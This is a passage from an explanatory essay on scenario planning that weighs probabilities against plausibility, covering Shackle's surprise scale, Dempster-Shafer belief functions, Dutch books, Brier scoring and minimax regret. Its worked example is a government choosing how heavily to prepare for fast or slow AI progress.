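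But people who agree that a scenario is plausible may still disagree widely about how likely it is. Two Rolls-Royce managers could both call the rise of India and China plausible while one put it at 10% and the other at 70%. They would want very different budgets for it, and their disagreement would surface when the company divided the money. Ramírez and colleagues define plausible scenarios as "neither too improbable nor too familiar", so the two managers must also have a rough idea of where "too improbable" begins.

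Planners who object that a team cannot agree on a probability are assuming that each member has one, so they cannot easily also hold that probability does not apply to scenarios. The objection is also easy to answer, because planners can report the spread of estimates without making the group settle on one.

### Whether rough numbers would be acceptable

Many planners object specifically to precision. In Millett's summary, they say a probability looks exact and so encourages managers to assume an accuracy it lacks. The Oxford planners rule out "precise" probabilities. Cambridge Econometrics' *The tyranny of the present and how to avoid it* warns against the "exclusive use" of probabilistic methods, which leaves room for using them alongside others.

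A planner who objects only to the precision of a single probability can give a range instead. Scientific American describes the scale that British intelligence analysts follow, on which "likely" means a chance of between 55% and 75%. It also gives an example of what can happen without such a scale. In 1961 American military chiefs judged that a planned invasion of Cuba had a 30% chance of success, but the report that reached President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed.

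Ranges largely answer the objections about checking and about teams. A planner who cannot defend 22% may be able to defend "between 10% and 40%", and managers who disagree over whether a scenario's probability is 20% or 35% can agree that it is below 50%. Keynes would not have accepted even a range for the price of copper twenty years ahead. Anyone who believes the world is open in Shackle's sense will likewise find a wide range no more meaningful than a narrow one.

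The other two objections apply to rough probabilities as much as to exact ones. A manager who sees only a ranking can still neglect everything except the most likely scenario. A warning that changes what governments do can make a forecast of "likely" wrong as easily as one of 62%. But a planner can accept both objections and still use probabilities, because the objections concern how planners publish probabilities and whether they state what action each one assumes.

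### Treating every scenario as equally likely

Taken literally, the advice to treat all scenarios as equally likely makes each one's probability depend on how many scenarios the planners happened to write.

In the government's table, equal weighting gives each of the three scenarios a probability of one third, and heavy preparation has the lowest expected loss. Suppose someone on the team splits slow progress into two scenarios, one in which research stalls and one in which investors withdraw. The losses are the same in both, and nobody has learned anything about AI, but with four scenarios the probability of fast progress falls from 33% to 25%. Adding a third slow scenario, in which governments restrict the technology, lowers it to 20%. If the team had instead split fast progress in two, according to whether one company leads or several do, its probability would have risen to 50%.

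| Scenarios in the set | Chance of fast progress | Wait | Modest preparation | Heavy preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, middle, fast | 33% | 40.0 | 25.7 | **21.0** |
| Two slow, middle, fast | 25% | 30.0 | 20.5 | **19.5** |
| Three slow, middle, fast | 20% | 24.0 | **17.4** | 18.6 |
| Slow, middle, two fast | 50% | 55.0 | 34.3 | **23.3** |

The last three columns give expected losses in billions, with the lowest in bold. Adding one slow story almost removes the advantage of heavy preparation, and adding a second makes modest preparation the better choice. A team could cause this shift deliberately, or by accident because it found slow progress more interesting to write about. The company that crosses two uncertainties to get four stories faces the same problem, because a third uncertainty would give it eight stories and halve the probability of each.

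Planners can justify giving scenarios equal weights if they draw the boundaries so that each scenario is about equally likely. Some guides, including Schwartz's, recommend scenarios of roughly similar probability. The adviser who gave a 30% chance of AI doing most office work by 2032, 40% between 2033 and 2040, and 30% later or never could use those dates to define fast, middle and slow scenarios with roughly equal probabilities, but she would need to have estimated the probabilities first.

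Planners can give every scenario equal attention without assigning probabilities. Rolls-Royce did this by requiring every proposal to address all three of its scenarios. This works for reviewing a proposal because considering one more scenario takes an hour or two of discussion. But when the company must decide how many engines to build, discussing every scenario is no longer enough to treat them alike.

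## Whether plausibility is different from probability

Planners who refuse to give their scenarios probabilities still reject some. A team that drops an extraterrestrial invasion from its list will usually call it implausible rather than improbable. If the two words mean the same thing, the team is using rough probabilities under another name, and if they don't, planners should be able to explain the difference.

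Plausibility has proved difficult to distinguish from probability. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, pointed out that people who study the future often use the three words interchangeably. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, still found no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it. Writers on scenarios use the word in at least five ways, some much closer to probability than others.

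### Five meanings of "plausible"

In the loosest usage, a plausible scenario is one that could happen. Van der Helm wants planners to distinguish plausibility from mere possibility. That seems wise, because almost anything could happen, including a meteor hitting the port next year. A planner who calls a scenario plausible in this loose sense claims little more than that its probability is above zero.

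Some planners call a story plausible when its parts fit together. If that only means the story has no contradictions, it has little to do with probability, because a consistent story can still be very unlikely. But planners usually want each event to lead believably to the next. If a rival canal takes half the port's ships and the port then hires more dockers, they will want to know why. Asking whether a port would do that is close to estimating a conditional probability, the probability of one event given another. A planner can do this for every step and still have no view on how likely the canal is.

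"Plausible" can also mean that a story fits what people already know. Derbyshire and colleagues quote Connell and Keane, who study how people judge plausibility and count a scenario as plausible if it is consistent with past events. They also cite a study in which participants in scenario planning judged stories by comparing them with their own experience. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, similarly require enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable". Plausibility in this sense is hard to convert into a probability. If other countries have dug canals like the port's rival, planners have good evidence that one could open here, but that hardly helps them choose between a 5% chance and a 50% chance. This sense of plausibility is also a problem for planners who prefer plausibility because they think probability ties them to the past,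 since judging plausibility by what has already happened ties them to the past too.

Plausibility can also mean that the audience finds the story credible. *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, by Eidinow and Ramírez, describes how people establish this in conversation. One person tells a story, a second doubts part of it, and the first revises it until they agree. They then take it to a third person. Ramírez, who also helped develop the Oxford approach, had earlier traced the word's history with Cynthia Selin, and their findings, as Eidinow and Ramírez summarise them, support this meaning. In the sixteenth century "plausibility" could mean a disposition to approve, and it still meant seeming believable while mathematicians were making probability something to calculate. Ramírez and Selin think Thomas Bayes blurred the distinction again in the eighteenth century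 by bringing subjective belief into probability.

A story's credibility depends on its listeners, so it is different from probability, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a listener doubts that the port city would turn its docks into housing. The storyteller adds that a developer has already bought the land, and the listener is satisfied. The story now has one more condition that must hold, so its probability has fallen or stayed the same. An objection can also improve a story by exposing a real mistake. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, proposes that readers who took no part in writing a scenario judge it by how it is told, how far they trust its source and methods, and their own worldview. If so, an oil executive and a climate campaigner could disagree about whether the same scenario is plausible without either being mistaken about the evidence.

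Finally, many people call a scenario plausible when they think it is likely enough to matter. In this sense, a plausible scenario is one whose probability is above an unstated cut-off. *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviews the definitions and concludes that plausibility combines a judgement of likelihood with a judgement of the knowledge behind it. It recommends giving the two separately, with an imprecise probability for the likelihood and a rating for the strength of the knowledge. This is sensible, because an analyst who calls evidence for some risk from AI "weakly plausible" could mean that the risk is small or that the evidence is thin, and a reader should respond differently to each.

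A probability cut-off also makes a scenario's plausibility depend on how finely planners divide the future. Suppose they call anything above 10% plausible, and fast AI progress has a probability of 15%. It counts as plausible if they treat it as one scenario, but if they split it into three scenarios of 5% each, none of them does.

Urueña distinguishes two ways planners use plausibility. They can use it to filter out scenarios that seem too unlikely to consider, which is close to using probability. They can also use it to open up a discussion by asking how something might come about, which requires no measure. Much of the dispute is about the first use, but the planners who defend plausibility most strongly tend to have the second in mind.

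The disagreement also follows older divisions in the field. Derbyshire, summarising Ramírez and Selin, lists three: between qualitative and quantitative work, between people who want to approximate prediction and people who think it impossible, and between people who consider scenario planning an art and people who consider it a science. A planner's position on these tends to determine whether she prefers "plausibility" or "probability". Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reject the choice between the two and recommend that planners combine them in more ways.

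### Shackle's scale of surprise

None of these meanings comes with rules for calculation. G. L. S. Shackle did supply such rules, and in the 1980s Shell's planners noticed that his work resembled theirs. Shackle agreed, writing to Michael Jefferson of an "essential unity" between his ideas and scenario planning at Shell.

In Shackle's theory, as Derbyshire explains it, a person imagines an outcome and asks how surprised she would be if it happened while she still saw the world as she does today. Zero means she would not be surprised at all, because nothing seems to stand in the outcome's way. The top of the scale, say 10, means she thinks it impossible. She is measuring disbelief, and Shackle thought she could disbelieve one outcome without changing her view of the others.

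The ratings therefore don't have to add up to a fixed total. If the government's adviser gives slow and middle progress 0 and fast progress 3, then thinks of a war that destroys the chip factories, she can rate the war without changing the other three ratings. Under equal weighting, splitting slow progress into three stories cut the probability of fast progress from 33% to 20%, but it leaves the surprise rating of fast progress at 3. The only requirement is that at least one item must be rated 0 if her list covers every possibility, because it would be odd to be surprised whatever happened.

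Shackle's measure of surprise differs most sharply from probability in how it combines events. The surprise of two events both happening is the larger of their separate surprises, provided that neither makes the other more surprising. A story with twenty unsurprising details is therefore unsurprising, though twenty independent details at 95% each have a joint probability of only about 36%. This may be why planners feel that a long story can be as plausible as a short one.

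The rule gives strange results when each detail is a little doubtful. Shell's "three miracles" scenario required, among other things, success in several oil provinces, each with a 30% chance. If success in any one province had rated 3 for surprise on Shackle's scale, success in all of them would also have rated 3, however many provinces there were.

The scale has the same trouble with many similar outcomes. In a lottery with 14 million sets of numbers, one set must come up, so at least one must rate 0. Nothing distinguishes one set from another, so all of them must rate 0. Someone who holds one ticket would then be no more surprised to win than someone who holds seven million. Shackle would have left lotteries to ordinary probability, since anyone can repeat the draw and count the results. He meant his theory for what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances they are made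 in, so nobody can face the same decision again. Derbyshire's example is Shell's choice to reduce its refining capacity before the oil crises of the 1970s. But a crucial decision can also involve many similar outcomes, such as the years in which AI might become able to do most office work.

Derbyshire accepts that Savage's followers can answer the point about crucial decisions, since subjective probabilities do not come from repeated trials. But he thinks it still counts against these probabilities that they must add up to 1. A planner who thinks of a new outcome has to lower her existing probabilities to make room for it, and Shackle denied that people think this way. He dismissed the usual remedy, a category like Kaplan and Garrick's "other", as an admission that the list of outcomes is incomplete. It is such an admission, but it lets the planner take the new outcome's probability from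 "other" and leave the rest of her estimates unchanged.

Shackle also had his own method for choosing. For each option, the decision-maker finds the one possible gain and the one possible loss that grip her most, allowing for both their size and how surprising they would be. She then compares the pairs. The government's table contains only losses, so she needs to find only one outcome in each row. Suppose she shrinks a loss by 10% for every point of surprise (Shackle set no such rate). Fast progress, rated 3, then grips her most in every row. The reduced losses are 70 billion for waiting, 42 billion for modest preparation and 21 billion for heavy preparation, so she prepares heavily. The 15 billion that heavy preparation costs if progress is slow does not affect her choice, and would not even if it rose to 20 billion. This method suits planners who want to focus on extremes, but it ignores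 how often the government would pay for preparations it did not need.

Later mathematicians developed a theory of possibility that resembles Shackle's scale reversed, with 1 for events that seem entirely possible and 0 for impossible ones. *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) examines how the theory could help in thinking about the distant future. A possibility of 0.3 can be read as meaning that the event's probability is at most 0.3. On this reading, the theory is a cautious way of using probability, in which the analyst gives only an upper limit.

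### Dempster and Shafer's plausibility

The statistician Arthur Dempster, in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer, in a 1976 book, developed a theory in which "plausibility" is an exact quantity. Someone using the theory divides a total weight of 1 among the claims the evidence supports, and can leave some of the weight uncommitted.

Suppose the government consults ten advisers about AI. Three have evidence that progress will be fast, two have evidence that it will be slow, and five say their evidence does not distinguish between slow, middle and fast. An analyst who treats the advisers as equally good puts 0.3 on fast progress, 0.2 on slow progress and 0.5 on "slow, middle or fast".

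Her belief in an outcome, written Bel, is all the weight that supports it specifically. The outcome's plausibility, written Pl, is all the weight that does not count against it:

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

The only evidence against fast progress is the 0.2 assigned to slow progress, so the plausibility of fast progress is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The only evidence against slow progress is the 0.3 assigned to fast progress, so its plausibility is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Both amounts count against middle progress, so its plausibility is 1 − (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5.

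| | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Middle progress | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fast progress | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The plausibilities add up to 2 because the uncommitted half counts towards all three outcomes. Middle progress has a plausibility of 0.5 although no adviser has any evidence for it in particular, so a high plausibility can reflect ignorance as much as support.

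The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much the analyst does not know, which a single probability cannot do. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's Miss Julie could give each player in the familiar tennis match a belief and a plausibility of 0.5, and each player in the unfamiliar match a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Using both measures would distinguish an adviser who says "equally likely" from one who says "no idea".

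The two numbers can be used as the lower and upper limits of a probability, so that fast progress has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. The government doesn't need to narrow this range, because heavy preparation has the lowest expected loss wherever the uncommitted weight goes. Even if all of it went to slow progress, heavy preparation would cost 19.5 billion on average, compared with 21.5 billion for modest preparation and 30 billion for waiting. If only one adviser had evidence of fast progress, two had evidence of slow progress and seven could not tell, the range would still describe the government's ignorance accurately but would not settle the decision, because waiting would be best if the uncommitted weight went to slow progress and heavy preparation would be best if it went to fast.

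### What a bet reveals

Many decision theorists reply that anyone who has to bet reveals a probability, whatever she calls it. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if progress is fast. If the government's analyst would buy it at any price under £40 and sell it at any price over £40, she is treating fast progress as having a probability of 0.4. As Derbyshire reports the argument, an observer can work out a person's subjective probabilities from her decisions even when there are no frequencies to count.

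Plausibilities cannot serve as prices of this kind. If the analyst valued tickets on slow, middle and fast progress at £70, £50 and £80, she would pay £200 for a set that is certain to return £100. She can avoid this by buying only at or below her belief and selling only at or above her plausibility. For the ticket on fast progress, she would pay up to £30, sell for £80 or more, and refuse to trade in between. Nobody could then guarantee that she loses, and her prices would give a range instead of a single number.

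The decision theorist's best answer is that governments cannot refuse to trade, because a minister who declines to choose has chosen to wait. But a single choice reveals only a range of probabilities. Compared with modest preparation, heavy preparation saves 30 billion if progress is fast, but costs an extra 10 billion if it is slow and 6 billion if it is middling. A minister who prefers heavy preparation because it lowers the expected loss is acting as if fast progress had a probability of at least one sixth. She might think it was 20% or 90%. To find a single number, an observer would have to put many hypothetical choices to her, and her answers would have to be consistent.

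This reply works against planners who think they can act without taking any position on the odds. It is weaker against someone who hasn't yet decided what to do. She knows that any choice will be consistent with some probabilities, and wants to know which ones she has reason to accept. If the evidence doesn't settle that, the bet forces her to pick some probabilities without giving her a reason to accept them.

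### What people do with the two words

Planners who use the standard method ask for the two most extreme values that are still plausible, hoping to stretch people's thinking further than a question about probable values would. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether this works in their 2025 article. In September 2021 they recruited 264 people with university degrees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants estimated the number of deaths from COVID-19 in England in February 2022 and the median UK house price in August 2022, knowing that the figures for August 2021 were 2,989 deaths and £264,244.

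For each quantity, participants studied a diagram of causes that could push the figure up or down, then gave a high value and a low one. The researchers asked each person for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values, using only one of the three words. Each person had a simple diagram for one quantity and a complex one for the other, but the diagram's complexity made no significant difference overall. The table gives the average gap between the high and low values.

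| Prompt | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |

Asking for surprising values instead of plausible ones clearly widened the ranges for house prices, roughly doubling them. The evidence on deaths is weaker because the difference came entirely from the simple diagram. The "surprising" answers there had a standard deviation three times their average, so a few enormous estimates probably account for much of the difference.

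"Plausible" and "probable" produced similar ranges, and in two of the four comparisons the plausible range was the narrower one. The only statistically significant difference was a small one, for house prices. Its p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the two words had the same effect, was 0.039. That figure matches a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the direction the researchers had predicted. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two words could still have different effects, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized differences and could easily have missed a smaller one. If "plausible" broadens people's thinking at all, it does so much less than "surprising".

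People could still tell the two ideas apart when asked about them directly. After making their estimates, participants rated how well 11 statements matched the word they had been assigned. Those given "plausible" treated "likely to happen" and "has happened many times before" as belonging together, and treated a compelling story, coherent causes and the absence of anything to block the outcome as a separate group. This second group is close to what Shackle meant by an unsurprising outcome. Those given "surprising" treated the statements about plausibility and probability as one group. Many people may therefore have a separate idea of plausibility that makes little difference when they have to give a number.

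The experiment compared words, and no participant gave a numerical probability. The researchers measured how wide the ranges were but didn't check whether wider ones contained the actual figures more often, so "surprising" may have produced better preparation or just wilder guesses. Participants worked alone for about 20 minutes on a single step of the method, and most had no special knowledge of epidemics or housing. Real planning teams talk for days, and according to Eidinow and Ramirez, these conversations make a story plausible.

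## The case for putting probabilities on scenarios

The government's adviser can call all three of her scenarios plausible and still leave the minister unsure what to do. Waiting is best if AI progress is slow, modest preparation if it is moderate, and heavy preparation if it is fast. Decision theorists argue that the minister has to weigh these cases by their probabilities.

### Expected loss

The standard advice is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If slow progress has a probability of 0.80, middle progress 0.15 and fast progress 0.05, the expected loss from waiting is 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 100, or 8 billion. The table shows the expected losses, in billions, for these probabilities and two other sets, with the lowest loss in bold.

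| Weights (slow, middle, fast) | Wait | Modest preparation | Heavy preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | **8.0** | 8.8 | 16.2 |
| 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | 22.0 | **15.7** | 18.3 |
| One third each | 40.0 | 25.7 | **21.0** |

The losses in each scenario are fixed, so the best option depends only on the probabilities. If the adviser leaves them out, the minister will supply her own, perhaps without noticing, and she probably knows less about AI than the adviser does. Two ministers could read the same report and one could wait while the other prepared heavily, without either realising that they disagreed about the probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made a similar complaint about emissions scenarios.

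It is less obvious why the minister should care about an average. A government that faced many unrelated choices like this one would do best in the long run by minimising expected loss, but it will make this choice once. For single choices, decision theorists rely on a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which shows that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions chooses as if she were minimising an expected loss, on some scale of how bad each outcome is. One condition is that she can compare any two gambles, either preferring one or finding them equally good. A planner who says she cannot compare waiting with preparing, because she has no idea of the odds, rejects that condition, so the theorem gives her no reason to change her mind.

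Losses can be measured on a scale other than money. Suppose harm grows with the square of the loss, so that losing 100 billion is four times as bad as losing 50 billion. With the first set of weights, modest preparation then has the lowest expected harm and waiting has the highest, although waiting still has the lowest expected loss in money. A minister can therefore be very cautious about disasters without exaggerating how likely they are.

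### Bets that lose whatever happens

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. They treated a degree of belief as a betting price, so someone whose degree of belief in an event is 0.35 should be willing to buy or sell, for £35, a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens.

Suppose the adviser gives middle progress a probability of 0.35 and fast progress 0.15. A week later an official asks how likely it is that progress will be faster than slow, and she says 0.40, forgetting that her earlier figures add up to 0.50. A bookmaker who knows nothing about AI could then sell her two tickets that each pay £100 if they win, one on middle progress for £35 and one on fast progress for £15, and buy from her, for £40, a ticket that pays £100 if progress is either middle or fast. She loses £10 whatever happens, because if progress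 is slow no ticket pays, and if it is middle or fast she collects £100 on one of her tickets and owes the bookmaker £100 on the one she sold.

A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book, and anyone whose prices break the rules of probability can be offered one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Conversely, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if its prices obey the rules.

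The threat of losing money is a poor reason to obey the rules. The adviser can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who placed the same bets the other way round would hand her a certain £10. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might also sensibly risk $2 on either of two bets, but not on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore favours a reading closer to Ramsey's, in which the bets only reveal a fault that was already there. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the rules "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The adviser priced the same event at £50 and at £40, depending on how the question was put. That matters even if nobody bets, because a ministry's budget could depend on which question it asked.

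The argument applies only to people who already give probabilities, because a planner who has no degree of belief in fast progress has no price for a bookmaker to exploit. It also doesn't determine which probabilities to give, since all three sets of weights in the table pass the test. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out that Dutch book arguments restrict degrees of belief but not preferences, so the adviser could hold perfectly consistent probabilities and still refuse to minimise expected loss.

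### The weights that a choice implies

In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), the statistician Abraham Wald asked which rules for making decisions from data are worth considering. Some rules minimise expected loss for some set of probabilities. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any rule outside this group there is one inside it that does at least as well whatever the truth turns out to be.

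The game theorist David Pearce published a closely related result in 1984, and Battigalli's *Justifiability and Dominance* (2026) proves it for a finite number of options and scenarios. An option is best under some set of weights if and only if no mixture of the options does strictly better in every scenario. A mixture can be a random choice between options, or a policy that applies one option in part of the country and another elsewhere, provided that each option's losses are proportional to the share of the country it covers.

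Suppose officials design a bad version of modest preparation, which costs 8 billion if progress is slow, 20 billion if it is middling and 70 billion if it is fast. Neither of the other options costs less in every scenario, because waiting is worse if progress is fast and heavy preparation is worse if it is slow. But a government that waited in half the country and prepared heavily in the other half would lose 7.5, 19 and 65 billion, which is less in every scenario. So whatever weights the minister uses, the average of the expected losses from waiting and from heavy preparation is lower than the expected loss from the bad programme. At least one of the two must therefore have a lower expected loss than the programme, which means the programme cannot be the best choice under any weights.

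The harder half of the proof shows that if no mixture beats an option in every scenario, the option must be best for some set of weights. Imagine a game in which a critic picks a mixture and a defender of the option picks the weights. If the critic goes first, the defender can always answer by putting all the weight on a scenario in which the option does at least as well as the mixture. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the critic gains nothing by going second, so the defender can choose weights in advance under which no mixture does better than the option.

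Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, extend the result beyond games and show that it can fail in infinite settings if certain technical conditions do not hold. They also prove a version for planners who don't want to rule out any scenario. If no mixture of options does at least as well as a given option in every scenario and better in at least one, that option is best for some set of scenario probabilities that are all above zero.

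Results like these do not show that everyone is really using probabilities. The three weightings showed that all three options in the government's original table pass, so a minister who picked one at random would pass too.

The result restricts a government more when it makes several choices about the same scenarios. Suppose the ministry decides to wait, which is best only if the probability of fast progress is at most about 11%. The treasury pays 3 billion for insurance that returns 12 billion if progress is fast, which is worthwhile only if that probability is above 25%. No single set of probabilities justifies both decisions, though each is reasonable under some. Together they cost 3 billion if progress is slow, 23 billion if it is middling and 91 billion if it is fast. Skipping the insurance, preparing modestly in 40% of the country and waiting elsewhere would have cost less in every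 scenario, at 2, 16.8 and 84 billion. Two departments using the same scenarios without probabilities could easily make this mistake, and a shared set of probabilities would prevent it. Departments could also make it by separately following a decision rule that doesn't need a single set of probabilities.

### Keeping score

Forecasters also want numbers so that they can find out later how good their forecasts were. If a planner writes that a rival canal "could well" open by the end of 2029, no outcome will prove her wrong, but a harbour master who puts the probability at 0.65 can be scored once the outcome is known.

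The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The harbour master scores (1 − 0.65)², or about 0.12, if the canal opens in time, and 0.65², or about 0.42, if it doesn't. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

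Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. Suppose the harbour master believes the probability is 0.65 but announces 0.90 to sound decisive. By her own estimate, she has a 65% chance of scoring 0.01 and a 35% chance of scoring 0.81, an average of 0.29. Announcing 0.65 would give her an average of about 0.23, the lowest expected score of any forecast she could make.

For a set of scenarios, the forecaster adds up their squared differences. An adviser who had given the government's scenarios probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 would score about 0.07 if progress turned out slow and 1.57 if it turned out fast. One who gave them equal weights would score 0.67 whatever happened. The confident adviser risks her reputation, and after enough forecasts, ministers would know whether to listen to her.

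After scoring the predictions of political experts, Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments in the 2010s. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events and received Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of such forecasts. Some consistently scored better than the rest, so scoring can identify whose probabilities deserve attention. Most of the questions closed within about a year, while most scenarios cover much longer periods.

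A good score can also be misleading when people act on the forecast. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn gave the example of a waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly, serves them poorly and gets the bad tips he expected. His forecasts are accurate, but he cannot learn from them how those customers would have tipped after good service. Planners whose clients act on their probabilities can make the same mistake and still score well.

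### What numbers do in a planning team

Millett's argument for probabilities is based more on how companies behave than on theorems. In his experience, when scenarios have no probabilities, teams and executives favour the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and hopes. An oil company, for instance, might spend far more time on a future of high oil prices than on one in which drivers switch to electric cars. The team would find it harder to neglect the electric-car future if it had to give that future a 45% chance.

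He also argues that asking for a number makes people explain their reasoning. If one manager says 10% and another says 50%, somebody will ask why, and they may find that one is assuming a law will pass, which the other has never considered. Planners who leave out probabilities to preserve the group's agreement may prevent a discussion the group needs.

Probabilities also help a company distinguish the future it expects from the one it wants. If the team gives its preferred scenario a 15% chance, it can ask which events would raise that figure and whether the company could bring any of them about.

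Finally, planners can revise probabilities as news arrives. Suppose the adviser begins with probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 for slow, middling and fast progress. An AI system then passes a test that she thought it had a 20% chance of passing by now if progress was slow, 40% if it was middling and 60% if it was fast. Using Bayes' theorem, she multiplies each scenario's probability by the chance of a pass in that scenario, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives about 0.30, 0.42 and 0.27. Heavy preparation now has the lowest expected loss, at 20.4 billion against 23.0 billion for modest preparation, so the test result should change the government's policy. Someone with an unweighted set of scenarios could see that the result was evidence for fast progress, but couldn't tell whether it was strong enough to justify changing the policy.

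Millett bases these claims on more than 100 scenario projects, most of which used Battelle's software or his own company's. He had no comparison group of similar teams that worked without numbers, and the clients who hired him presumably liked numbers already. He recommends probabilities when there is enough time and money for the analysis, the team is comfortable with judgement-based probabilities, and managers value quantitative work and understand its limits. Where these conditions are missing, he thinks the approach of Wack and his successors may work better.

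### Poor estimates and invented ones

The most serious objection is that experts' long-range probabilities may be bad. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, review studies that found experts well calibrated when forecasting weather, horse races and interest rates, and others that found clinical psychologists and judges of maize poorly calibrated. They think experts do well when they know the subject, are used to stating probabilities and get frequent feedback. American weather forecasters have all three advantages, and for some kinds of weather their judgements were more accurate than the available statistical techniques. Experience alone is not enough, since blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, were no better than lay people at judging how often certain hands come up, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention.

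Somebody who forecasts AI progress over fifteen years gets almost no feedback. Wright and colleagues conclude that in such cases an analyst can only make sure that the probabilities are consistent with each other. The Dutch book argument is a case for this consistency, but consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A metre rule that is 99 centimetres long gives consistent measurements that are all wrong. In two of Wright and colleagues' own studies, people with more consistent probabilities were no better calibrated than the rest.

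Decision theorists can reply that a probability does not have to be accurate to be useful. Suppose the adviser gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 when the best-informed estimate would have been 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The government prepares modestly, and its expected loss under the better estimate is 21.2 billion. Heavy preparation would have reduced that to 19.8 billion, so her error costs 1.4 billion, whereas waiting would have raised it to 32 billion. A large error made with confidence costs much more. If she gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 when equal weights would have been right, the government waits, and its expected loss is 40 billion instead of 21 billion. An adviser who knows that her estimates could be this far off should say so and give a range.

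Leaving the numbers out does not avoid poor judgement either, because the minister then has to rely on her own judgement of how likely each scenario is. Reidar Bratvold, a professor of decision analysis quoted in Sam Savage's *Simulation Trials vs. Scenarios* (2020), shares Morgan and Keith's worry that a few stories make people overestimate how probable those futures are. Scenarios without probabilities give readers no figure to correct this impression.

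The other worry is that people can make numbers up. A consultant can type 50%, 35% and 15% onto a slide in a minute, and the audience cannot tell them from the result of a month's work. Because the weights decide the outcome, an adviser who wanted heavy preparation could get it dishonestly by moving ten points from slow progress to fast. She could also steer the minister without numbers, by writing the fast scenario more vividly, but a percentage would probably give her more authority than a good story.

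People can guard against invented numbers by questioning them. If an adviser changes her probability by ten points, her colleagues can ask what she learned that justified the change. They can also compare her figure with the probabilities of events they understand better. Savage suggests asking whether any new scenario is more or less likely than an asteroid strike. Someone who gives fast progress a 15% chance should think it slightly less likely than rolling a six with a fair die. If she would much rather bet on the die, 15% is not her real estimate.

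## Choosing when no one agrees on the probabilities

Suppose the government's advisers cannot agree on the chance of fast AI progress, but the minister still has to choose. She can follow a rule that needs no probabilities, work out how large the disputed probability would have to be to change her decision, or use all the advisers' estimates at once.

### Worst cases and regrets

Under the minimax rule, the minister chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The largest losses are 100 billion for waiting, 60 billion for modest preparation and 30 billion for heavy preparation, so she prepares heavily.

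She would do the same if fast progress had a one-in-a-million chance and progress were otherwise certain to be slow, losing 15 billion to avoid an average loss of 100,000. Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that the rule is equivalent to minimising expected harm with an aversion to risk so extreme that the worst scenario outweighs all the others, however small its probability.

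A minister who follows the rule can also focus on a disaster she can do almost nothing about. Suppose her advisers add a war that destroys the chip factories, with losses of 150 billion if she waits, 149 billion if she prepares modestly and 151 billion if she prepares heavily. The rule now favours modest preparation. Compared with heavy preparation, that would save her 2 billion in the war but lose her an extra 30 billion if progress were fast.

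Planners can avoid this problem with minimax regret, which energy planners call least worst regret. The regret of an option in a scenario is its loss minus the loss of the best option in that scenario. The minister chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again heavy preparation.

| Regret in billions | Slow progress | Middle progress | Fast progress | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
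| Wait | 0 | 8 | 70 | 70 |
| Modest preparation | 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Heavy preparation | 15 | 6 | 0 | **15** |

The war would add regrets of only 1, 0 and 2 billion, so it would not affect her choice.

Anderson and Zachary tested minimax and minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 with minimax and 0.329 with minimax regret. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would have averaged 0.325, so ignoring the probabilities raised the average cost only slightly. But if one scenario were almost certain, an informed planner would average about 0.25, while minimax regret would still average 0.329.

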